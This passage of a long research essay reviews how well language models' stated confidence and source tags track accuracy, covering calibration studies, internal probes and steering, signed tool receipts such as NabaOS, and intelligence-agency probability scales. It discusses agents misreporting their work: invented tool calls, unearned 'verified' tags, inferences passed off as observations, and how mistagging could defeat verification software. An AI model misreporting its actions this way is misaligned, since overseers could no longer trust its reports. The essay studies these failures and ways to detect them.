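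Cacioli goes further and classifies the confidence ratings of all seven models as invalid, using a strict screen adapted from clinical personality tests. The screen is based only on whether each rating is above or below 50%, and a model fails if more than 95% of its ratings fall on one side. A model that rated its right answers between 85% and 95% and its wrong ones between 55% and 65% would fail, even though its ratings would separate the two perfectly. The raw figures are better evidence of saturation than the classification is.

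Cacioli also asked the models to choose among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but this prompt disrupted their answers. Five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether words would have worked better than numbers.

### Higher confidence in invented facts

Confidence ratings that are higher for false answers would mislead readers, rather than just give them little information as saturated ratings do. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* reports this pattern in four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When asked "How confident are you in this answer?", the models gave ratings with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. By the formula above, a model that used only two ratings would score 0.28 if it gave the higher one to false answers 44 percentage points more often than to true ones.

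The questions came in five types:

- common facts, such as the capital of France
- true but implausible facts, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped
- plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name
- obvious inventions, such as treaties that never existed
- questions nobody could answer, such as what is in the next room

The models' confidence was highest for the plausible inventions, moderate for facts, and lowest for unanswerable questions. The paper attributes this to training that rewards fluent text. An invented syndrome is easy to describe fluently, while an obscure fact requires the model to retrieve specific details. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

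The result probably depends on the type of question. Cacioli's study included two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both had AUROC values above 0.5 on ordinary trivia (0.683 for Llama). A model that misremembers a date makes a different kind of error from one that accepts a made-up syndrome because the question mentions it. The paper reporting the inversion gives only a range of AUROC values, with no breakdown by model or type of question, so one type of question may account for most of the inversion.

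Ratings with an AUROC of 0.28 still contain information. If they were consistently inverted, a reader could reverse them and get 0.72. But reversing them would make them misleading on ordinary trivia, and readers often don't know which kind of question they have asked.

### What a reader of the text can verify

The same paper proves two theorems about what one can achieve when only the output text is visible. Its example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B there is no such study, and an honest model declines to answer. Let $\pi(r \mid q)$ be the probability that the model gives response $r$ to question $q$, and call the model honest if it gives the appropriate response with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The question is the same in both worlds,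 so the model's probabilities are too. To be honest in both, it would need

$$\pi(\text{conclusion} \mid q) + \pi(\text{decline} \mid q) \;\ge\; 2(1-\varepsilon)$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the right-hand side is greater than 1, which is impossible for the probabilities of two different responses.

Giving the model access to documents would let it tell the worlds apart, but by the second theorem, training may still fail to make it honest. Suppose a supervisor rewards the model's answers but can check only some of them. If a plausible claim would take too much work to check, the supervisor sees the same thing whether it is true or fabricated, and gives the same reward. The model then gets the same update in both cases and cannot learn to treat them differently. Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on.

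A computer has checked the core proofs, so any dispute is about the assumptions. The first theorem holds the model fixed while the world changes. But if Dr. Yamamoto had published the study, a model's training data would probably have included something about it, and the model would respond differently from one trained in a world without it. The theorem also assumes that a model can only answer or decline. A response such as "I doubt this study exists, perhaps 20%" is what advocates of confidence labels want, but the theorem's definition of honesty doesn't cover it.

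The second theorem covers only responses that are impractical to check. Training on questions with easier-to-check answers might carry over to these responses, as it partly did when Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to state its confidence. The paper also excludes efforts to enforce honesty during training, which is odd for a theorem about learning.

The theorems are a good reason not to accept a "95%" that can't be checked. But they don't imply that stated confidence is uninformative on average, nor do they predict the inversion.

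### Information the model has but does not state

A low AUROC in one setup shows that a model's confidence ratings did little to separate right answers from wrong ones under that prompt and on those questions. The model may still have had information that would separate them. In Cacioli's data, each of the seven models gave nearly constant ratings, but the average confidence across models tracked question difficulty (a correlation of 0.50). Other prompts can also bring out more of this information.

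*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* also finds a better signal inside the models, called entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly favors one. It distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757, while features of the text, such as length and hedging, never exceeded 0.70. Entropy failed on citations, where the models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones.

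Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B for information about whether their answers would be correct. A model represents the text it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can look for a direction in this space along which some property increases, such as the chance that the model will answer correctly.

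To find that direction, they had each model answer the same questions 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to predict this success rate from the model's state before it began to answer. The prompt didn't mention confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B (before training as a chat assistant), the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. A second probe, fitted under a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, predicted the number the model would state.

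Miao and Ungar then compared the directions of the two probes. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model. They conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state, and that it is overconfident because it fails to use information it already has when stating its confidence.

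Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the probes are about as unrelated as two random directions would be. The readings of perpendicular probes can also be correlated. If $a$ and $b$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the internal states across questions, the covariance of the readings is $a^\top \Sigma\, b$, which can be large even when $a^\top b = 0$. When the model only rated its confidence, finding the directions by subtracting the average state for low values from the average state for high values instead gave a similarity of up to 0.26.

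When a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, this second measure fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they describe reading the internal state before the model had written anything, so writing the solution cannot have caused the shift. Being asked for a solution may have caused it.

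Their intervention is more persuasive. They asked each question with 11 notes that encouraged more or less confidence, then subtracted the model's average internal state when it gave low ratings from its average when it gave high ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the internal state while the model wrote its rating raised or lowered the rating. On math problems, this raised Mistral's average stated confidence from 65% to 99% or lowered it to 23%. They then used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, and steered the stated number toward that estimate. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on math problems to between a third and a tenth of its original value.

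The improvement shows that the model contained information about accuracy. It doesn't show that the model can report that information, because the better numbers came from a probe that the researchers had fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. The researchers could have reported the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model, but chatbot users have no access to the probe or the steering.

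### Components that raise the stated number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They used chat versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To measure the tendency toward high ratings before the model wrote one, they took the model's raw scores $z_c$ for the possible ratings and compared a high set $H$ with a low set $L$:

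$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99 and $L$ six from 0 to 30.

They then took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one. They selected the cases where this sharply reduced the gap and traced which internal connections accounted for the reduction. In Qwen, the top 3,000 of about 528,000 connections alone reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap in the four combinations of model and dataset they tested.

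Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, they were mainly the blocks that process each word position separately, in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they also included two attention heads, which move information between positions. The components were largely the same across different sets of questions, so the effect seems to depend more on the model than on the subject.

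A control experiment suggests that these components respond to the model's own answer rather than to the correct one. When asked "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", Qwen had answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced this with the correct answer ("politician"), a paraphrase of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an irrelevant one ("board game"). Across the questions they used, the correct answer lowered the gap by 8.50, the paraphrase by 8.24, the plausible wrong answer by 7.71 and the irrelevant one by 8.68. Because these reductions were all large and differed little between true and false replacements, they conclude that the model is confident in what it said rather than in what is true.

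This is some of the strongest evidence for the view, and it fits Kim and Kang's finding that small models barely favor a correct answer over a plausible wrong one. But the researchers had selected cases in which the truth lowered the model's confidence. They set aside another group in which the truth raised it, and none of the ten most important components in that group were among the first ten. So the model may have some sensitivity to truth that this part of the analysis leaves out.

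To reduce overconfidence, they subtracted part of the ten most important components' typical contribution to high ratings, only while the model was stating its confidence. The table shows the results at the best subtraction strength, along with those of Miao and Ungar.

| Study | Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, math problems | 0.149 | 0.037 |
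| Miao and Ungar | Mistral 7B, math problems | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5 7B, math problems | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, factual questions (PopQA) | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions (PopQA) | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.171 | 0.074 |

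Zhao and colleagues reduced ECE substantially, but they may have done so mostly by lowering every rating. Their steering method makes the same adjustment on every question, and they don't report AUROC. They also tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy and normally leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. It brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008, lower than steering did.

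The Brier scores are consistent with this. Increasing the steering strength for Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, the ratings had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Current commercial models

Nearly all the mechanistic evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internals and small open models are cheap to study. Miao and Ungar say they don't know whether their findings hold for larger models. Developers publish few calibration figures for commercial models, and new models often replace the ones that outside researchers have tested. Dai and Wang provide a comparison from early 2026, averaged over three benchmarks:

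| Model | Share right | Most common rating (share of answers) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 95 (42%) | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 90 (36%) | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 95 (51%) | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100 (68%) | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 100 (56%) | 0.74 | 0.17 |

These models' ratings also cluster on round numbers, but they still separate right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. GPT-5.2 seems to give 95 by default, yet its departures from that number seem to be informative about accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that stated confidence is only a manner of speaking.

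The figures for Gemini call for some caution. It gave 68% of its answers a confidence rating of 100. It got 79% of those right, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. If these numbers described a single pool of answers, AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, even if Gemini had ranked all its other answers perfectly. The reported AUROC of 0.79 is an average over three benchmarks, and it is possible only if Gemini behaved very differently across them.

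Later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are still overconfident. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that leading models still give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

Most people who use chatbots never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge reliability from the wording. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test closer to that situation. Every day for ten weeks, the charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff scored the answers on five criteria, including transparency, which covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

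Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland who was given the English rule this way would have had no hint from the wording that they should check it.

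## The view that labels should come from records, not from the model

Supporters of record-based labels want the software that keeps the log, not the model, to attach the "verified" tag, because the log can show whether the tag is true. A model may write "verified" out of habit, even when it has checked nothing.

How much of a label can come from a log depends on what the label covers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links in an agent's history by source. The software that runs the agent records *instrumented* links, such as which command produced a certain output. A person or another model adds *inferred* links afterward by judging what depends on what. The agent asserts *declared* links, such as citations, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest. The model wrote all three tags on the answer about the failed export, so all three are declared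 in this sense, including the one that reads "inferred".

In their scheme, a link of the form "this evidence supports this claim" is never instrumented. Software can log disk usage, for example, but somebody still has to judge whether it explains a failed export. The case for record-based labels is therefore stronger for what an agent did and saw than for what it concluded.

### How NabaOS labels a claim

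*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes NabaOS, a working system of this kind for agents that use tools such as email search. For example, a user might ask the agent to check for messages from Alice.

1. The model requests an email search, and the *runtime*, the software around the model, carries it out.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results (3) and some extracted facts, such as the sender (Alice) and a subject line ("Deadline update"). It adds hashes of the input and output, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change.
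3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the search results and the receipt's ID, with an instruction to tag each factual claim in its answer with a source category and the ID of the receipt behind it.
5. Verification software compares the tagged claims with the receipts.
6. The user gets the answer with a trust level for each claim or paragraph.

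The signature is a keyed hash (HMAC). With $k$ as the secret key, the paper gives it as

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{ID} \mid \text{tool} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{time})$$

Nobody without the key $k$ can produce a valid signature, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a search that never ran. The paper states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula includes neither that number nor the extracted facts. Someone with access to stored receipts could change a result count from 3 to 5, and an auditor would notice only by recounting the results in the raw output. This omission matters for later audits, though it should matter little for live checks.

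The source categories come from the Nyāya school's list of ways of knowing, with a later addition for knowledge from absence:

| Source of the claim | Example | What the software checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output (*pratyakṣa*) | "Alice sent 3 emails" | The receipt is genuine and has the same count and facts | The tool's data |
| Inference (*anumāna*) | "Alice seems worried" | The receipt lists emails from Alice | The reasoning |
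| Outside source (*śabda*) | "Interest rates are expected to rise, according to Reuters" | The agent fetched a Reuters page | Whether the page supports the claim |
| Absence (*abhāva*) | "No emails matched" | The search returned zero results | The choice of search terms |
| None (ungrounded) | An opinion | Nothing; the software flags the claim | Anything |

Another category covers comparison and analogy (*upamāna*). The paper requires a check that the comparison is valid but doesn't explain how the software would perform it.

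If the model writes "Alice sent 5 emails", the software finds a 3 in the receipt and reports a mismatch. "Alice seems worried" passes because emails from Alice exist, but "Alice seems delighted" would pass for the same reason. The paper argues for showing the category because a plain verified/unverified stamp would have to either mark as verified a worry that the tool never reported or mark as unverified an inference that may well be right.

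Software can wrongly approve even a count if it checks the number and the name separately. If the search had been for "deadline" and had returned two emails from Alice and one from a colleague, the receipt would contain both the number 3 and the name Alice. The software could then pass the false claim "Alice sent 3 emails".

The system still depends on the model to supply the tags. About 92% of responses from Claude included them, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open models, and the software treats a response without tags as ungrounded. Without tags, the software can still catch invented receipts, wrong counts and false reports of "nothing found", but it can't separate inferences from observations.

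### The benchmark

The paper tests NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each consists of a request, simulated tool outputs and a response. In 600 of them the response is clean, and the other 1,200 contain an inserted error, with 200 of each type:

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
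| A wrong fact, such as the sender's name | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Overall, NabaOS reportedly caught 91% of errors and raised false alarms on 4% of clean responses. The best alternative, a classifier that looked at features of the response, caught 68% and raised false alarms on 10%. The six error types are equally common, so their detection rates should average 91%, but they average 87%. The rates by language do average 91%, so the two breakdowns are inconsistent. At either 87% or 91%, NabaOS caught far more errors than the classifier.

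The result that matters most for labels is how often claims at each trust level were right:

| Trust level | Share right |
|---|---|
| Fully verified | 98.7% |
| Mostly verified | 94.2% |
| Partial | 82.5% |
| Ungrounded | 71.2% |
| Unreliable | 23.4% |

These labels look much more informative than most of the confidence ratings that models write. They also separate claims with no tool evidence, which were still right 71% of the time, from claims marked unreliable, which were wrong about three times in four. But the paper doesn't report how many claims fell into each level, which is needed to calculate AUROC. It also doesn't break accuracy down by source category, so its ranking of tool output above inference remains untested.

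All the errors were artificial, and they closely match what the checks look for. For example, changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" creates an error that comparing counts will catch. The paper concedes that real errors may be subtler, and that a misleading paraphrase of a tool's output could get through. The usefulness of the warnings also depends on how often real agents misreport their work. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers contained an error and the software matched its headline results. It would flag about 46 of the bad answers and 38 good ones, so nearly half the warnings would be false alarms. Among the roughly 916 answers it let through, only four or five would be wrong.

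The 82.3% figure for inferences presented as facts matters most to a reader who wants to tell "verified" from "inferred", but it depends partly on the model tagging its claims correctly. If the model tags an inference such as "Alice is worried" as tool output, the software falls back on a rough comparison with the facts in the receipt. A model that tagged everything as tool output would defeat this part of the system.

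The misses on invented tool calls are harder to explain, because a receipt either exists or doesn't. One possible cause is that software can check only the claims it finds. *Pitwall* (2026) describes this problem in a system that writes motor-racing strategy briefings. A pattern-based extractor found at most two claims in texts that contained 4 to 15 checkable facts, so a text could score a perfect 1.00 because its only extracted claim was true. An extractor that used a language model found 8 to 15 claims per text.

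### What a valid receipt leaves open

Most of the errors among NabaOS's fully verified claims came from tool outputs that had genuine receipts but contained wrong data.

An agent can also report a true result for the wrong question. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, mention an agent that reports searching the region "Montreal" when its request actually went to "Ashburn". They propose having separate programs intercept the agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and comparing these with the agent's own account to produce a fidelity score between 0 and 1 that the agent doesn't write. They have not yet published full results. They also point out that two runs can contain identical tool calls made for different reasons, so the agent's stated reasons remain self-reports.

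Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give a general condition for when a record can settle a claim. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in a run, $\phi(\tau)$ the part that the record keeps, and $c(\tau)$ the truth value of the claim. The record is sufficient for the claim if, for all possible runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

$$\phi(\tau_1) = \phi(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2)$$

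A record can settle whether a claim is true only if the claim is true in every run that would leave that record, or false in every one. A receipt with the search terms and results can settle "the search returned 3 emails", but no receipt can settle "Alice seems worried", since a calm Alice could have sent the same three emails.

Zhu and Chang applied the condition to 12 kinds of claim about a simulated marketplace, such as how much profit a seller made. Generic signed receipts settled none of them because they left out necessary inputs, such as what the goods were worth to the buyer. Records designed for these claims settled all 12. That is largely true by construction, but the generic receipts' failure is a useful warning that a fully signed log can still lack the information needed to settle a particular claim.

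Missing records are also a problem. An agent that ran its tests three times and passed once can support "all tests pass" with a genuine record of the passing run. Zhu and Chang address this by signing a list of planned runs before any of them starts. When they withheld one final receipt in a trial with 30 runs, the software returned "inconclusive" instead of "pass". NabaOS issues a receipt for every tool call in a session, which would also reveal the two failed runs if somebody looked for them.

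Records can also end up attached to the wrong claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved claims between otherwise valid records. A citation plus a separate activity log exposed only 18% of these swaps, and giving both the same run number exposed 23%. The detection rate rose to 99% when they tied each claim's exact wording to the source passage, the version of the source and the sequence of actions that led to the claim. Across all types of substitution, they caught 1,275 of 1,280.

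These methods all depend on the recording software to record events accurately. The agent-tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed have no reported protection against later changes to their logs, so outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the logs.

A log of what a system retrieved may not show what the model read. In an experiment by Ozturk and Aydiner, the software selected a text containing the answer for 221 questions, but in 118 of those cases the text never reached the model. A repaired version kept the text every time. Even when the text does reach the model, the model may answer from memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that if the retrieved document was also in the training data, the output can be identical whether the model read the fact or remembered it. A "from the source" tag could then be false even though the source contains the claim. The paper proposes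 comparing the model's internal states with and without the document, which requires access to the model.

### Computing whether evidence supports a claim

Software that labels conclusions as well as actions needs a way to judge whether they are supported. The simplest is to count shared words. Hu and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the source passage. Their integrity checks had rejected all 144 records with structural damage, but this rule accepted all 16 claims they had written to fool it. On a small set of ordinary examples, it accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims. After they added checks for conflicting numbers, names and statements, it accepted none of the 11, and in a larger test of 384 pairs it wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims.

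The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM), the record format by Ozturk and Aydiner, shows how such scores can turn into labels. Software applies a list of rules in order and stops at the first match:

- SPECULATIVE: the evidence score is below 0.05.
- CONTESTED: the evidence score is at least 0.20, but coherence is below 0.40.
- OUTDATED: freshness is below 0.30.
- STABLE: four scores clear their thresholds, including 0.60 for evidence and 0.72 for coherence.
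- PROBABLE: either evidence reaches 0.35 and declared confidence 0.45, or a separate "grounded confidence" reaches 0.55.
- UNCERTAIN: none of the other rules applies.

With fixed rules, anyone who has the scores can reproduce the label. But one of the two ways an answer can be labeled PROBABLE still uses declared confidence. Ozturk and Aydiner also haven't tested whether answers marked STABLE are right more often than those marked PROBABLE. They proposed a test of whether the labels are consistent but haven't run it.

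Each score also carries its own basis label: "measured", "heuristic", "synthesized" or "unavailable". If a score is missing, the software must record the reason instead of entering a zero. This rule is sensible, but "measured" can mislead too. KLM's word-overlap score has that label, yet on a set of constructed examples it averaged 0.890 for claims the evidence contradicted and 0.780 for claims the evidence supported. Changing one number or adding a "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence while leaving most of its words in place. According to the implementing author, this score no longer affects the final label.

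They also built a detector that looks for conflicting numbers, dates, names and negations. It caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test set. On answers from live use, one version caught 19 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 34 of 137 clean ones. A broader version, which also flagged claims the evidence didn't address, caught 33 but wrongly flagged 46. Neither version met the standard they had set in advance. The two test sets aren't directly comparable, but the drop is a reason to be cautious about NabaOS's benchmark, which also uses constructed errors.

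Ozturk and Aydiner deserve credit for publishing these failures. Their results suggest that judging whether the records support a claim is currently the weak part of record-based labeling, and that moving this judgment from the model to other software doesn't make it reliable.

### Labels passed between agents

AI agents often pass findings to one another, and a label helps the final reader only if each agent passes it on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with claims that a fact-checking dataset lists as neither supported nor contradicted by the available evidence. Each claim passed through five agents, which had to summarize it for the next one. In one condition, the agents received only text. In the other, they also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return these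 fields with the claim. The agents ran on five small open models, with either the same model at every stage or a different one at each.

When one model handled all five stages, between 84% and 94% of the outputs at each stage kept the fields intact. In the mixed chain, nearly 100% did at every stage except the fourth, where Mistral 7B kept them intact in 64.6% of outputs.

These rates compare each output only with what that agent received, so an agent that copies a status changed by an earlier agent counts as a success. Cao and Dou don't report the share of claims that kept their fields all the way through. That share can't be more than 64.6% in the mixed chain or 84% in the same-model chains. If losses at the different stages were independent, it would be about 60% in the same-model chains.

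When the fields were passed along with the claims, 96% of the outputs still meant the same as the original claim after five stages of the mixed chain, compared with 31% for plain text. Some of this improvement may come from the format, since the agents had a separate field for the claim and could copy it. The plain-text result is a problem for any label carried over into a summary, because a label that was accurate for the original sentence may be false for the reworded one.

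The experiment also contains a small example of how empty process labels arise. The prompt asked every agent for a "verified" summary, although none of them could verify anything.

### Direct tests of source tags

Nobody seems to have published the most obvious test, which is to collect a model's own "verified", "inferred" and "assumed" tags on real tasks and count how many claims under each tag were right. NabaOS's benchmark came close, since its annotators recorded the correct source category for every claim, but the paper reports only how often models supplied tags, not how often those tags were correct.

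*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell words they had generated from words they had been given. They recognized their own words almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because those words were still in the text. They were less accurate on words they had been given. In one setup, Gemma 3 12B was right 47.9% of the time, about chance, while Llama 3.3 70B was always right. Most mistakes happened when a model had misread the word. When the word was read correctly, estimated accuracy was at least 91% for every model with a reliable estimate. Larger models may therefore be able to track where information came from, but tracking the source of a single word is much easier than tracking the sources of a conclusion drawn from several files.

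*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Four models answered questions about firms from the firms' public records and had to support each answer with exact quotations. Software can check a "quoted from the source" label by searching for the words, and between 1% and 30% of a model's cited answers failed that check. Even when all of an answer's quotations were genuine, only 49% to 73% of answers were right, depending on the model. An accurately labeled answer could still be wrong because a model's answer doesn't have to follow from the passage it quotes.

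Software can also compute tags from agreement between models, without any records. In *EdgeJury*, Kumar (2026) had four small model instances answer the same question, then used another model call to compare the claims in a combined answer with those four answers. A claim got the tag "consistent" if at least three of the four supported it and none contradicted it. The tag's reported precision of 94.2% measures how often people who read the answers confirmed that the models agreed. It doesn't measure whether the claims were true, and a misconception shared by all four models would still get the tag.

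Kumar does report accuracy for whole answers to multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The system was right 76.2% of the time overall, and 88.7% of the time on the 85.4% of questions where every claim was tagged "consistent". These numbers are hard to believe, though they would make the tag useful if correct. For them all to hold, the remaining answers must have been right only about 3% of the time, far below what random guessing would achieve.

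## What intelligence agencies learned from standard confidence language

Readers need to agree on what a label means, even when it is computed from a log. Supporters of fixed scales and scorekeeping think this agreement matters more than who assigns the label. Intelligence agencies have worked for more than 60 years on shared meanings for words such as "likely", but they have seldom counted how often their "likely" claims come true.

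### Kent's table and the 1976 trial

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, published a table of probability words in the agency's journal in 1964. He assigned each word a central value and a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Kent called colleagues who disliked such numbers "poets" and those who favored them "mathematicians", according to Marchio's history of the dispute, *If the Weatherman Can* (2014).

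The mathematicians had their best chance at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military. Senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague phrases such as "hostilities possibly will". In January 1976, the agency began printing two labels in some of its reports: a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid, and a letter (A, B or C) for the analyst's confidence in the source material.

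At the end of the trial, the DIA surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and felt that they increased their confidence in the agency's judgments, but few liked the letters. In July, the DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main report series. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years.

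Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the DIA's use of percentages ended. Its main supporters left office in 1977, and a study that year, based on interviews with 97 users and producers of intelligence, found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch seem too precise. Don Mathis, who had written reports with percentages, blamed a lack of training and the failure to track consistently whether judgments proved right. The DIA knew that readers liked the percentages, but without consistent tracking it didn't know whether events it had rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time, or whether the readers' extra confidence was justified.

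### The current US scale

US agencies now use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The table compares the scale's seven bands with Kent's terms.

| ICD 203 band | ICD 203 terms | Kent's nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote | almost certainly not (2–12%) |
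| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable | none |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable | probably not (20–40%) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds | chances about even (40–60%) |
| 55–80% | likely, probable | probable (63–87%) |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable | none |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain | almost certain (87–99%) |

An 85% chance is "probable" on Kent's scale but "highly probable" on the current one, and Kent's scale had no term for a 15% chance. So even an official definition helps only readers who know which scale the writer used.

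ICD 203 dates from 2007. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. The amended text adds rules on annual training and on an ombuds office that handles complaints about analysis, but keeps the seven bands.

The directive also requires something close to basis labels. Analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and from the judgments they draw from both. If an assumption is central to the argument, they must state it and explain what would change if it were wrong. Agencies must regularly review their reports against these standards, but the directive doesn't require them to count how often events in each band happen.

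An official scale may also have little effect on how people read the words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probability the writers meant by terms such as "very unlikely". About half of the participants were in Australia. The researchers measured how far each answer overlapped with the official band. For example, an answer of 1% to 15% for "very unlikely" shares 10 percentage points with the official 5% to 20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

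The average overlap between readers' interpretations and the official range was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after them. Neither a link to the full table nor a pop-up with the range helped much. Readers apparently need the number next to the word, and even then their interpretations differ somewhat from the official definition.

Analysts may not use the scale much either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. The article proposes four broader bands, on the grounds that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points. This reasoning overstates how precise the current scale is, since five of its seven bands are 10 to 25 points wide.

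The article also suggests giving an AI model the same reporting that analysts have, asking it for a probability, and comparing its estimate with theirs. When the writer asked ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, it answered "possible", which meant 30% to 50% on the proposed scale. Disagreeing with the model might lead analysts to reconsider their reasoning. But the comparison can't show which estimates to trust more unless someone scores both sets against what happened.

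### Scored forecasts from a Canadian division

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts for accuracy, which the DIA had neglected to do. They studied 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior government officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. They used nine values on a scale from 0 to 10, with "very unlikely" at 1 and "almost certain" at 9. A manager reviewed each forecast. The finished reports left out the numbers, so officials saw only the words.

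Two experts from outside the division determined whether the events had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them checked. Mandel and Barnes began with every judgment in the reports and narrowed them down in several steps:

| Judgments included | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number attached | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
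| Forecasts by one analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

The analysts' probabilities distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.94, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they didn't achieve this by being cautious. Senior analysts did better than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909), and easier forecasts did better than harder ones (0.966 against 0.913).

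The Brier score was 0.074. Stating the overall frequency of events for every forecast would have scored 0.240. Split into the same three parts as before, the score is

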